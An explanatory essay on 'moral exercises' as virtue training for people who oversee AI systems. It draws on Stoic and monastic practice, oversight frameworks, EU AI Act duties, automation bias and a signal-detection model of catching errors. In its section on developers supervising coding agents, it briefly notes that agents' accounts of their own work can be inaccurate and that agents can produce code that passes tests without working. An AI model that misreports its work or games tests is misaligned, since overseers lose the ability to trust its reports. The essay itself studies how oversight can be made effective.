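# Moral exercises and the virtues of people who oversee AI systems

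## What is a moral exercise, and where does the idea come from?

A moral exercise is a structured activity in which people practise moral attention and judgement on a concrete case, first alone and then in a group. In 2023, Teresa Scantamburlo of Ca' Foscari University of Venice, Silvia Crafa of the University of Padua and Giovanni Grandi of the University of Trieste proposed using such exercises with the people who build, run and supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their proposal belongs to virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from a person's character rather than from rules or consequences. It draws on religious and philosophical traditions much older than computing.

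Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system gives a patient an unfavourable diagnosis, with a probability of 90%. The doctor in charge has doubts because something in the patient's history doesn't fit the diagnosis well, but the system has usually been right and the patient is waiting to hear. The doctor can accept the result, override it or ask colleagues, and must also decide whether to mention that a machine produced it. *Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Scantamburlo, Crafa and Grandi, 2023) uses a simpler version of this case, in which the only question is what to tell the patient.

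The doctor is an AI actor, a term Scantamburlo and her colleagues take from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It covers anyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, including those who deploy or operate it, so the engineers who trained the system and the hospital that runs it are AI actors too. The doctor is also carrying out human oversight, which means deliberately monitoring an AI system while having the power to intervene and reduce harm. A person assigned to that work is an overseer. Scantamburlo and her colleagues use "oversight" broadly, for every choice that influences how the algorithm behaves, not only the check on its final output, so they want exercises for developers as well as doctors.

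Whether the doctor handles the case well depends partly on technical knowledge and the time and authority to act, but also on the doctor's character. Some people would notice what doesn't fit in the patient's history and feel responsible for the outcome, while others would pass the result on. A virtue is a stable disposition to notice, feel, judge and act well, acquired through practice. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, hold that people have to cultivate such dispositions in themselves, and they designed the moral exercise as a way to do so.

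### What the method claims

The case for moral exercises rests on a causal chain. Neither paper sets it out in one place, but the argument needs all of it:

1. Repeated practice forms dispositions.
2. Those dispositions change how people oversee AI systems.
3. Better oversight reduces harm.

Each link needs its own evidence, because each can fail while the others hold. People can enjoy an exercise, do it well and be no different a month later. A doctor can become more attentive and still approve diagnoses without checking them properly, because the clinic allows only four minutes per patient. An attentive doctor with plenty of time may override a correct result, in which case the intervention hurts the patient. Participants' praise for a session in a questionnaire is evidence about the session, but it is very little evidence about overrides and none about the effect on patients.

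Scantamburlo and colleagues say their exercises train moral dispositions, not technical skills, and do not expect them to overcome the cognitive difficulty people have in judging algorithmic output. The exercises therefore can't help with a good deal of oversight. If the doctor has no way to tell whether a 90% figure is trustworthy, being attentive will lead them to question it but won't help them decide whether to trust it.

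### Principles and checklists

The proposal came out of dissatisfaction with AI ethics. Institutions around the world had published guidelines built on principles such as transparency, justice and non-maleficence (not doing harm). Critics complained that the principles were too abstract to guide anyone, and researchers responded with tools for ethical assessment and auditing. Scantamburlo and colleagues think these tools created another problem by letting people assume that acting ethically means implementing a procedure or following a workflow.

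The doctor's case shows why a principle is not enough. Transparency seems to require telling the patient everything. Scantamburlo and colleagues suggest that leaving out some details of the diagnosis might help an unusually fragile patient to act and recover, and that the doctor should consult other doctors and the family. Many people would reject that as paternalism, but they would need a reason beyond the word "transparency", which both sides can accept.

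A checklist also fails, because the doctor can tick a box confirming that a human reviewed the output whether the review took ten minutes or ten seconds. Drawing on the legal scholar Riikka Koulu, Crafa and Scantamburlo describe a paradox here. Institutions introduce oversight to bring human discretion into an automated decision, but then define oversight as an encoded procedure, which treats the overseer as one more algorithm.

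Crafa and Scantamburlo draw an alternative from the historian Lorraine Daston's distinction between rules that work as algorithms and rules that work as models. People follow an algorithm mechanically, but they emulate a model, absorbing a general pattern and adapting it, much as a child learns its parents' ways and improvises with them in new situations. On this view, recognising an exception is part of following the rule, and doing it well takes experience and moral judgement as well as analysis.

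The criticism is fair but easy to overstate. A checklist protects the patient when the doctor is tired, and outsiders can hold the hospital to a published principle. Crafa and Scantamburlo offer the exercises as a complement to principles and tools. The exercises also follow a procedure, with worksheets and timed slots, but it organises the thinking and listening and leaves the verdict to the participants.

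Some participants in the 2024 pilots saw a problem with that freedom and asked what ensures that the resulting recommendations are morally correct. Crafa and Scantamburlo reply that moral decisions can hardly be sorted into correct and incorrect, and that a good decision process is easier to describe. This reply seems to dismiss the question too quickly. Several of the doctor's options may be defensible, but it would be wrong to present as certain a diagnosis that the doctor believes is false, and a group could agree on something equally bad even if its members listened to each other well. The method needs either participants who already have decent values or an outside check on what they decide, such as a set of principles.

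What Crafa and Scantamburlo supply instead of a test of correctness is a set of three "pillars" for designing a session:

- **Personal commitment:** participants examine their own reactions to the case and draw on their experience as professionals and citizens, not only on their technical expertise.
- **Relational understanding:** they work out what is at stake by listening to one another, since moral judgement depends on understanding one's relations to other people and not on stepping outside them.
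- **Practical wisdom:** the whole activity is meant to exercise the virtue of judging what general values and rules require in a particular case, which they also call "technomoral wisdom", after the philosopher Shannon Vallor.

### Philosophers and monks

The word "exercise" implies that people can train character somewhat as they train the body. The best-known modern account of this idea in antiquity is by Pierre Hadot, a French historian of philosophy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Hadot (1922-2010)*, he held that the ancient schools used dialogue, meditation and contemplation to form their students, not only to inform them. Crafa and Scantamburlo describe their aim in almost the same terms, as transforming AI actors and not just informing them. Neither of the two papers cites Hadot, so his account is better treated as a description of this kind of practice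 than as a documented source of the method.

The Stoics give the clearest examples of moral exercises. Their basic discipline was attention (*prosoche* in Greek), which meant constantly watching one's own thoughts and actions. In the morning a Stoic went over what the day would require, and in the evening he reviewed his faults and progress. Stoics also repeatedly applied their rules to imagined situations so that they would be ready to use them in real ones. People who oversee AI systems apply the same idea when they practise on an imagined case before a real one goes wrong.

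But on Hadot's account, these exercises were part of a whole way of living, which a person chose by joining a school. That choice was closer to a religious conversion than to adopting a theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats his example of Polemo, whose friends dared him, after a night of drinking, to attend a lecture by the Platonist Xenocrates. Polemo took up the philosophical life on the spot and later became head of the Academy, the school Plato founded.

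Christian monks adopted many of these practices. In his fourth-century life of the hermit Antony, Athanasius has Antony advise his disciples to write down their actions and the stirrings of their souls, as if they would have to report them to one another. Crafa and Scantamburlo name the monastic communities of the first millennium as their inspiration, but they are more interested in how these groups made decisions than in solitary self-examination. The communities were small and diverse, and they had to stay together despite disagreement and differences of rank. They practised discernment, a disciplined way of reaching a decision by examining one's own reactions and listening to others.

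The sixth-century Rule of Benedict gives an idea of what this involved. Its third chapter, *Of Calling the Brethren for Counsel*, requires the abbot to call the whole community together over any important matter and hear everyone because, it says, God often reveals the better course to the younger members. A commentary for the Catholic Church's Synod of Bishops points out that this was unusual in a society that favoured the voices of elders. The monks were to give their advice humbly and not defend it stubbornly. The abbot then made the decision, and everyone was to obey it. Anyone who adapts the practice for a modern workplace has to decide who will have the final say.

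A later and more elaborate model comes from Ignatius of Loyola, the Spanish priest who founded the Jesuit order. His manual *The Spiritual Exercises*, written in the 1520s, begins by comparing spiritual exercises to walking and running, and counts every way of examining one's conscience among them. In 1539 he and his companions used a group form of discernment to settle their own future. According to *The Deliberations of Our First Fathers (1539)*, Boston College's translation of their record, the hardest question was whether to vow obedience to one of the group. Each man was to pray over it privately, without discussing it with the others or asking for their arguments, so that nobody would sway him. He was also to think of himself as an outsider with no stake in the group. When they met, each in turn gave the reasons he had found against obedience. The next day each gave the reasons in favour.

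They decided unanimously, after deliberations that took almost three months. They had considered withdrawing for thirty or forty days to meditate and fast. They chose instead to stay in Rome and fit the practice around their work, partly to avoid gossip and partly because their preaching and other work would have suffered if they had withdrawn.

A recent Catholic synod used a very similar procedure. According to America, a Jesuit magazine, each person first spoke for up to three minutes about what stood out to them in prayer and reflection. Each then said what struck them in the others' words, and after that the group held a discussion, with silence between the rounds. The moral exercises for AI actors keep much of this structure, including private thought before anyone speaks and uninterrupted turns.

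### Grandi's "Esercizi Morali"

This tradition connects to AI through Grandi, whose project "Esercizi Morali" (Italian for "moral exercises") turned discernment into a set of worksheets. *Esplorare le esigenze di un gruppo di formatori* ("Exploring the needs of a group of educators"; Grandi, 2022) is a version for people who educate the young in church settings. It opens with greetings and a prayer. Participants unused to silence then spend fifteen minutes with their eyes closed, noticing their breath and heartbeat, then the noises around them, then their thoughts. Next, participants read a passage by the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn on why education is not enough without character, and write a few lines about what young people need before sharing their notes. At the end, each participant picks out the need that recurs most often and an "isolated voice", a point that came up only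 once but seems important.

The format was adaptable from the beginning. Grandi lets a group replace Solzhenitsyn with a passage of Scripture or a video clip. Scantamburlo and colleagues mention earlier trials in social services and criminal justice, and say that the exercise on shared values often ends in unanimity. The companions of 1539 were also unanimous. It is useful to know that a group agrees, but the group can still be wrong.

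The largest use took place in Trieste on 3–7 July 2024, at the 50th Social Week of Catholics in Italy, where the subject was how to encourage social and political participation. Grandi, Vanoncini and colleagues report in *Laboratori della partecipazione* ("Participation workshops") that about 1,200 delegates took part, in 44 circles of about 27 people each. In about six hours, they went from one proposal per participant to 19 recommendations, which the organisers ranked by the number of circles that had produced them. Facilitators learned their role in a briefing of about an hour. The organisers acknowledge tight timing, noisy rooms, a weak network and difficulty moving hundreds of people around, but they say that attendance held steady throughout.

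Grandi and colleagues conclude that the method produces shared consensus rather than a mere sum of opinions. Their evidence for this is thin, because the ranking was itself a count and they don't compare the result with any other way of running a large meeting. Trieste does show that the format scales and that facilitators can run it after very little training. Whether it changed the delegates is unclear, and the organisers' stated purpose was to give them an experience of participatory democracy, not to form their characters.

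### From a way of life to a workshop

The exercises changed in several ways when they moved to AI teams. Crafa and Scantamburlo describe no prayer or exercise in silence. Participants get a short description of an AI application instead of a literary or sacred text, then name risks and recommend ways to reduce them. In *Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI Systems*, which announced a session at a workshop in Mainz, Scantamburlo and Crafa (2024) wrote of "realistic ethical problems" in developing or using a system, and of refining the method for AI ethics education. Participants may be colleagues and managers who share little beyond an employer. Crafa and Scantamburlo appeal to citizenship and collective responsibility rather than to the common faith that the older practices could invoke.

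Losing the prayer need not matter much in itself. If Hadot is right, the exercises had already passed from pagan philosophy into Christianity, and their doctrine changed on the way. The greater loss may be the shared life and commitments around the exercise. After a council, Benedict's monks went back to living under the same Rule with the same people every day. The companions of 1539 had worked together for some five years and had already taken vows of poverty and chastity. Jesuit practice came to require that a group have a sense of communion and a commitment to carry out whatever it decides before it discerns together. A company can't assume that a group it brings together for an afternoon has either.

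Hospital staff, though, have professional standards and a stream of real cases, have known each other for a long time, and have to live with what they decide. In these respects, a ward team may be closer to a monastery than the Trieste delegates were, even though the delegates shared a religion.

A single session has good precedents as a way of consulting people. Benedict's abbot called the community together when a weighty matter came up, and the delegates at Trieste produced their list in a day. A hospital could reasonably hope to get a better-considered rule about disclosing machine diagnoses from one afternoon. But the tradition gives almost no support for using a single session to form character. Polemo comes closest to an exception, and his change came from a lecture followed by a life in the school.

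Crafa and Scantamburlo hold that virtue emerges gradually from habitual practice, so moral exercises should be a regular activity if they are to have a real impact. Yet each of their three pilots was a single session, which lasted four hours at a company and ninety minutes in the two university settings. They leave open whether to adapt the format to shorter slots or set a minimum length, and they warn that without meaningful reflection the exercise could become mere data collection.

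## What does effective oversight of an AI system demand of a person?

Moral exercises can improve oversight only if overseers fail partly through faults of character. Some do, but much of oversight depends on information, authority and skill.

### Monitoring and intervening

A 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy, law and other fields led to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

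Under that last clause, a doctor who reads every machine diagnosis carefully but never corrects a wrong one has not overseen the system effectively, because the patients are no safer. "Deliberate" means that a hospital has to give someone the job, train them for it and fit it into the organisation, rather than count on a colleague happening to notice a mistake.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish doing a task from overseeing it. In their example, an AI tool checks images of the head for bleeding, highlights suspicious areas and gives a probability, and radiologists or emergency doctors use its output to make a diagnosis. A senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a safety officer watches for signs that the tool is getting worse. One person can hold several of these roles. A radiologist who uses the tool and overrides a bad result is both a user and an overseer.

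Overseers work in a loop: they monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene if necessary and then monitor the effects. They do this at three levels at least:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report about one patient.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with patterns across many cases. A developer might notice that accuracy has drifted over several weeks and retrain the system.
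- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer might use patients' reports to order retraining.

The doctor with the 90% diagnosis works in real time. Even by paying close attention to this patient, the doctor probably can't tell whether the system treats one group of patients worse than another, because that shows up only in data from many cases.

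Researchers disagree about how much of this to call oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, exclude engineering decisions and the monitoring of system performance, even when the person overseeing the system also does them. Gaube and colleagues include much of that work at the systemic level, and Scantamburlo and colleagues use the word even more broadly. Under the narrow definition, a moral exercise for developers is training in responsible engineering rather than in oversight. It could still prevent harm, but we would learn little about whether it does from studies of people who check outputs.

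Effective oversight also takes three forms, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, so they must know enough about the situation to take over safely. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person intervenes on bad outputs and relies on good ones well enough that person and system together do better than either alone. An overseer who aims for synergy has to worry about the harm their own interventions cause.

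Effective oversight depends on much that lies outside the overseer. Gaube and colleagues group the conditions for it into human factors (knowledge, skill, motivation and behaviour), technical factors such as the interface and the system's reliability, and organisational factors such as time and clear responsibilities. To monitor well, people need access to the relevant information and have to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene well, they need a workable intervention, permission to use it, the skill to carry it out and the willingness to act. In this account, willingness includes how much risk a person tolerates and how responsible they feel, so it is one of the ways character affects oversight.

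The framework organises the problem, but Gaube and colleagues have not shown that using it reduces harm. They turned it into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. When they wrote down who did what in the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. It is useful to find this problem on paper, and better character might not have prevented it.

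### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues ask what must be true of the individual. They reason that people can reliably reduce a risk only if some action would avert it, they know about the risk and the action, they are able to carry the action out, and they want to. This gives four conditions, all of them necessary:

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How an overseer can lack it |
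|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The stop button is broken, or colleagues ignore objections by default |
| Epistemic access | Sufficient knowledge of the decision situation | The overseer can't tell what the system is doing or what an intervention would cause |
| Self-control | The ability to choose any available course of action and follow through | The overseer is severely short of sleep, or the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
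| Fitting intentions | Intentions that suit the role, above all the intention to reduce risk | The overseer is unmotivated, has a conflicting interest or means harm |

How fully each condition must be met depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a ranking and report the problem to the supplier.

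Sterz and colleagues adopt a definition on which a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They therefore sum up effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. To show why intentions matter, they describe a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings for people of colour. This person has the power, knowledge and self-control, and is fully to blame, but is a terrible overseer. Moral responsibility in this sense also differs from the virtue of responsibility, which is the disposition to treat an outcome as one's own concern. A doctor can be answerable for a wrong diagnosis without caring about it.

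Only self-control and fitting intentions are clearly matters of character. Causal power comes from the system's design and the authority an employer grants. Epistemic access comes largely from expertise, training and a usable interface. If the doctor's override doesn't change the patient's record, a doctor of better character would have the same problem.

Even self-control and good intentions depend on more than character. A disciplined person can lose self-control when short of sleep, and Sterz and colleagues think almost anyone would be ineffective in a monitoring job that was uneventful enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to research on job design. It suggests that motivating work could make fitting intentions more likely, though designers may not be able to stop people who mean harm.

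Character also has some influence on what a person knows. Sterz and colleagues chart how sixteen factors affect the four conditions. Conscientiousness (being self-disciplined, orderly and respectful of social norms) supports every condition except causal power. A conscientious doctor is more likely to open the patient's file and so more likely to know what is in it. Training is the only factor that can support all four conditions. The chart is based on the judgement of a team of researchers from several disciplines and doesn't show the size of any effect.

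### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

Article 14 mostly concerns how companies build and supply these systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, says that the people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

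- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

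Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk system has its own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* has the same wording after the July 2026 amendments.

These rules cover some of the four conditions better than others. The required authority and the power to override or stop the system give an overseer causal power, while understanding, interpretation and competence provide epistemic access. The clause on automation bias comes closest to self-control, but it requires only that overseers can stay aware of the tendency. A doctor can know all about automation bias and still click "approve" forty times in a row. Neither article covers an overseer's intentions. This may be sensible, since it is much easier for an inspector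 to test a stop button than to find out whether the overseer cares.

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The hospital's diagnostic system would probably fall into the second group, because EU law often treats diagnostic software as a medical device.

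The duties generally don't apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date until its design changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The same regulation weakened the duty to train staff, which covers AI systems in general, not only high-risk ones. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 had required organisations that supply or use AI to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff (quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy*, 2025). National market surveillance authorities were responsible for enforcing that version, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific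 level. EU lawmakers explained that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and put an extra burden on smaller companies in particular.

The measures still have to take into account employees' knowledge and experience, the context of use and the people affected by the system. A hospital could reasonably argue that a moral exercise helps with this, since it makes staff think about those people. But the law does not require moral training, and a short technical course would be an easier way to comply.

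### Relying too much, and too little

Automation bias has causes besides laziness. Sterz and colleagues point out that it becomes more likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other work. If nothing bad happens for a while, they may slip into what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". A doctor whose system has been right for months has good evidence that checking rarely changes anything, but the habit of not checking leaves the doctor unprepared for the unusual case.

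Some people make the opposite mistake and override accurate outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. Sterz and colleagues mention research suggesting that people in badly designed jobs may also override outputs to feel needed. A moral exercise that dwells on the dangers of AI could encourage unwarranted distrust as easily as healthy scrutiny.

Seeing the machine's answer first can distort a person's own judgement. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant becomes more likely to rate the risk as high, and pays more attention to facts that fit the score. Making people think about the case before they decide, or withholding the output until they have formed a view, seems to reduce the effect, although people like the system less when they have to think first. These changes to the procedure don't require anyone to become more virtuous.

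Making people answer for their decisions also has mixed effects. Someone who expects to have to justify a decision may pay closer attention. But if overseers have to file a report only when they override the system, they may accept an output they doubt because they don't think they could explain why well enough.

An overseer's sense of responsibility seems to depend partly on the options available. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. The paper therefore recommends that designers give overseers both a meaningful choice and a real chance to prevent bad outcomes. Because the finding is about how people felt, it doesn't show whether those with a choice would catch more errors. It does suggest that overseers who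 deny responsibility for a failure may be accurately describing how little choice they had.

Evidence on how well people oversee AI systems is mixed. Gaube and colleagues cite studies in which people missed inaccurate outputs or failed to intervene effectively, and others in which human intervention introduced new errors and biases. They also conclude that explaining a system's output doesn't guarantee that people will understand it or intervene reliably. Sterz and colleagues note cases in which human operators caught automated errors, and research that has clarified which factors affect people's ability to do so. How often overseers miss errors depends on the task, their expertise and how often the system is wrong.

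The problem may also grow over time, because people who rely on a system get less practice at the task and so may lose the expertise they need to check it. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 study of colonoscopy at several centres by Budzyń and colleagues, which examined whether exposure to AI erodes doctors' skills. If it does, a doctor could become a worse overseer without becoming any less attentive or well-meaning.

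### How developers oversee software agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that much of the research on AI oversight is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. In July and August 2025, the researchers interviewed 17 developers about supervising software agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming work on their own. All the developers used agents at least weekly for professional work, and 12 used them daily.

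The developers described four kinds of oversight. Before handing over a task, they set limits, for example by listing files the agent must never delete. They then planned the work with the agent and often broke it into small pieces they could test separately. They could also watch the agent work, and they reviewed the result.

The developers rarely watched in real time, and most never read the agent's reasoning as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and quick, so it was easier to wait for the result. Intervening midway also didn't work very well. One developer found that an agent wouldn't get back on track after a correction, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

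Most of the effort therefore went into reviewing finished code, which was hard because there was so much of it and the developers hadn't written it. They used four shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of it, for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar.

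Each shortcut saves time but has an obvious weakness. An agent's account of what it is doing isn't always accurate. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on code that passes its tests but doesn't work properly. Skimming is likely to miss subtle errors. Trusting the agent with unfamiliar work is the most worrying of the four, because the developer is least able to notice a mistake there. Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of automation bias here. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said they had reviewed every line and the lines "looked legit". That was diligent, but even a careful review is less reliable when the reviewer is new to the language.

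Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to too much information and too little time rather than as laziness, which seems right in many cases. Some developers also adjusted their scrutiny to the stakes. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes made only for demonstration. Another read and approved every line of serious software, because coworkers would make decisions that depended on a developer knowing exactly how the code worked. The second developer's attitude is close to the virtue of responsibility, although the coworkers' expectations presumably helped to sustain it.

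The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, because the researchers relied on developers' accounts of their work. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and participants generally had ample resources and gave their agents fairly small tasks. Longer tasks would leave more to review, and an error missed partway through would do more damage. For systems of many interacting agents, Gaube and colleagues think that real-time oversight may not be feasible and that people may have to build in limits before the system starts.

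### Willingness to intervene and ability to spot errors

Someone who misses an error may have failed to recognise it, or may have had doubts and let it pass. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates these two explanations. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task.

Suppose each output leaves the overseer with some degree of suspicion, represented as a number. In the equal-variance normal model, suspicion about correct outputs follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suspicion about wrong outputs follows a curve of the same width with a higher mean, *d′*. This mean, called discriminability, measures how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The overseer intervenes whenever suspicion exceeds a threshold, *c*, so a person with a low threshold is quick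 to intervene.

If Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, then:

- the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches is Φ(*d′* − *c*)
- the share of correct outputs that the overseer needlessly overrides is Φ(−*c*).

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. All the figures here are assumed for illustration. With *d′* = 1.5 and *c* = 2.05, the overseer catches Φ(−0.55), or about 29%, of the 50 errors and overrides about 2% of the 950 correct outputs. The table compares this reluctant overseer with two others.

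| Assumed overseer | *d′* | *c* | Errors caught | Errors missed | Needless overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 1.5 | 2.05 | 15 | 35 | 19 |
| Readier to intervene | 1.5 | 1.28 | 29 | 21 | 95 |
| Reluctant but better at spotting errors | 2.5 | 2.05 | 34 | 16 | 19 |

The readier overseer catches almost twice as many errors as the reluctant one, but overrides about five more correct outputs for each extra error caught. That could be an excellent trade-off if the error is a missed brain haemorrhage and the override means that a colleague takes a second look at the scan. It would be a bad one if overriding the system meant withholding treatment that the patient needed. The overseer with better discriminability catches more errors than either of the others and overrides no more correct outputs than the reluctant one.

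Intervening can make matters worse. Suppose that an override always corrects a wrong output and always spoils a correct one. If nobody intervened, there would be 50 wrong decisions. The reluctant overseer leaves 54 (35 missed errors and 19 spoiled outputs), the readier one leaves 116, and the one with better discriminability leaves 35. At a discriminability of 1.5, the best threshold would reduce the total only to about 48. These totals count all mistakes equally, but in a hospital some mistakes usually do more harm than others. If a missed error does more than about one and a third times as much harm as a needless override, the reluctant overseer is better than none.

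Unlike the model, real overseers get tired, learn, and spot some errors much more easily than others. Still, the distinction between discriminability and threshold helps to show what different kinds of training might do. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who practised on a system's errors got better at identifying them later, which sounds like an increase in discriminability, though they also report that the benefits of training vary across studies. A session that only made people braver about objecting would lower their threshold for doing so. That would help a team that had been suppressing well-founded doubts, but it could harm one that already overrode the system too often.

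Attentiveness might affect both discriminability and the readiness to override. A doctor who reads the patient's history more closely has better evidence about whether the AI's diagnosis is wrong, which should raise discriminability. The same doctor may also notice more things that look slightly odd and so override more readily. A hospital that counted only the errors its doctors caught would see an improvement either way. To tell the two effects apart, it would also have to count the correct diagnoses they overrode.

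## Which virtues would help an overseer, and how are virtues acquired?

A hospital that wants attentive doctors needs some idea of how people become attentive. Most virtue ethicists still start from Aristotle, who thought people acquire moral virtues by practice, much as they learn to build or play an instrument.

### Habit, skill and mood

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separates intellectual virtue, which comes mainly from teaching, from moral virtue, which comes from habit. People are born with the capacity for moral virtue but develop it only by acting. They become brave by standing their ground in danger, just as they become builders by building.

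Practice can also make people worse. Aristotle observes that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, which is why learners need a teacher. Similarly, a doctor who approves forty machine diagnoses in a row without opening the files is getting into the habit of not checking them. If Aristotle is right, people's everyday work shapes their character, so a ninety-minute exercise has to counteract any bad habits they form there.

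Aristotle argues that people can do just acts before they are just, because a beginner can do the right thing by chance or at someone else's suggestion, as a pupil can write a grammatical sentence without knowing grammar. A new doctor may at first read a patient's whole file because a senior colleague insists, and only later because the doctor wants to know what is in it.

Virtue also differs from skill in how we judge it. We can judge a builder by the house, but to act virtuously, a person must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging character. Suppose two doctors catch the same wrong diagnosis, one out of concern for the patient and the other because an inspector is in the room. The patient is equally safe with either doctor that day, but the second has less reason to be careful once the inspector leaves. Even an employer who cares only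 about results therefore has a reason to care about motives.

A virtue isn't a rule either. Aristotle thinks no rule settles every particular case, so people have to work out what suits the occasion, as they do in medicine and navigation. A virtue also isn't a mood, because we praise or blame people for how they are disposed to feel fear or anger, not simply for feeling it. Someone who leaves a workshop upset about a misdiagnosed patient has had a feeling that may pass within days.

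According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), it is reckless to credit someone with a virtue after one good act, or even a series of similar ones, without knowing their reasons. That makes virtue hard to measure. The encyclopedia also distinguishes full virtue from continence, which is doing the right thing while struggling against a contrary desire. Continence would be good enough for most oversight, since a doctor can read a file without wanting to, but it may be harder than full virtue to keep up through a long shift.

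Aristotle places each virtue at a mean between too much and too little, but the mean need not be the midpoint. If ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two pounds too little, the trainer shouldn't automatically order six, which might be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. Similarly, the right amount of checking depends on the system, the stakes and the overseer's experience. Aristotle says that the mean is what a person of practical wisdom would choose, but this gives little guidance to someone who lacks that wisdom.

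Aristotle also complains about people who discuss virtue instead of practising it, and compares them to patients who listen carefully to their doctors and then ignore the advice. This complaint applies in part to moral exercises, because talking about a case is not the same as overseeing a system. But participants also practise some of the skills they are supposed to improve, such as listening to a colleague or admitting a doubt in front of a manager. Aristotle would expect those acts to become easier with repetition. But he would expect people to become reliable at reading files late in the day mostly by doing it.

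### Vallor's practices and two lists of virtues

Shannon Vallor's book *Technology and the Virtues* looks for what Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics have in common. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Technology and the Virtues*, a review of the book, lists the seven elements of moral self-cultivation that she finds in all three. *Shannon Vallor's Technomoral Virtues*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, gives more detail on each. They apply to oversight as follows:

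1. Moral habituation means repeating right conduct, usually with a good example to follow, until it becomes easier and even pleasant. A junior doctor copies a respected colleague who always reads the history before looking at the machine's result.
2. Relational understanding means deciding from within one's particular roles and relationships, not as an imaginary impartial observer. A radiographer realises that the emergency doctor takes her silence as agreement with the AI tool.
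3. Reflective self-examination means comparing one's daily behaviour with one's ideals. Looking back over a month, a doctor finds that most of the doubtful results they let through came in the last hour of a shift.
4. Intentional self-direction of moral development means taking charge of one's own character. The same doctor asks a colleague to go through those late cases with them every Friday.
5. Perceptual attention to moral salience means noticing the facts that call for action and understanding why they matter. A loan officer sees that an applicant whom the software rejected for having no credit history arrived in the country last year.
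6. Prudential judgement means choosing well among the available ways to reach a good end. A developer who finds a fault in a live hospital system has to choose between shutting it down tonight and warning the staff who depend on it.
7. Appropriate extension of moral concern means caring about the right beings, at the right time and to the right degree. A team testing a recruitment tool thinks about the rejected applicants, whom it will never meet.

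Vallor considers the last of these the hardest to cultivate. She also says that classical virtue ethics lacks an adequate theory of how people develop moral attention. This gap matters for oversight, which depends heavily on noticing things.

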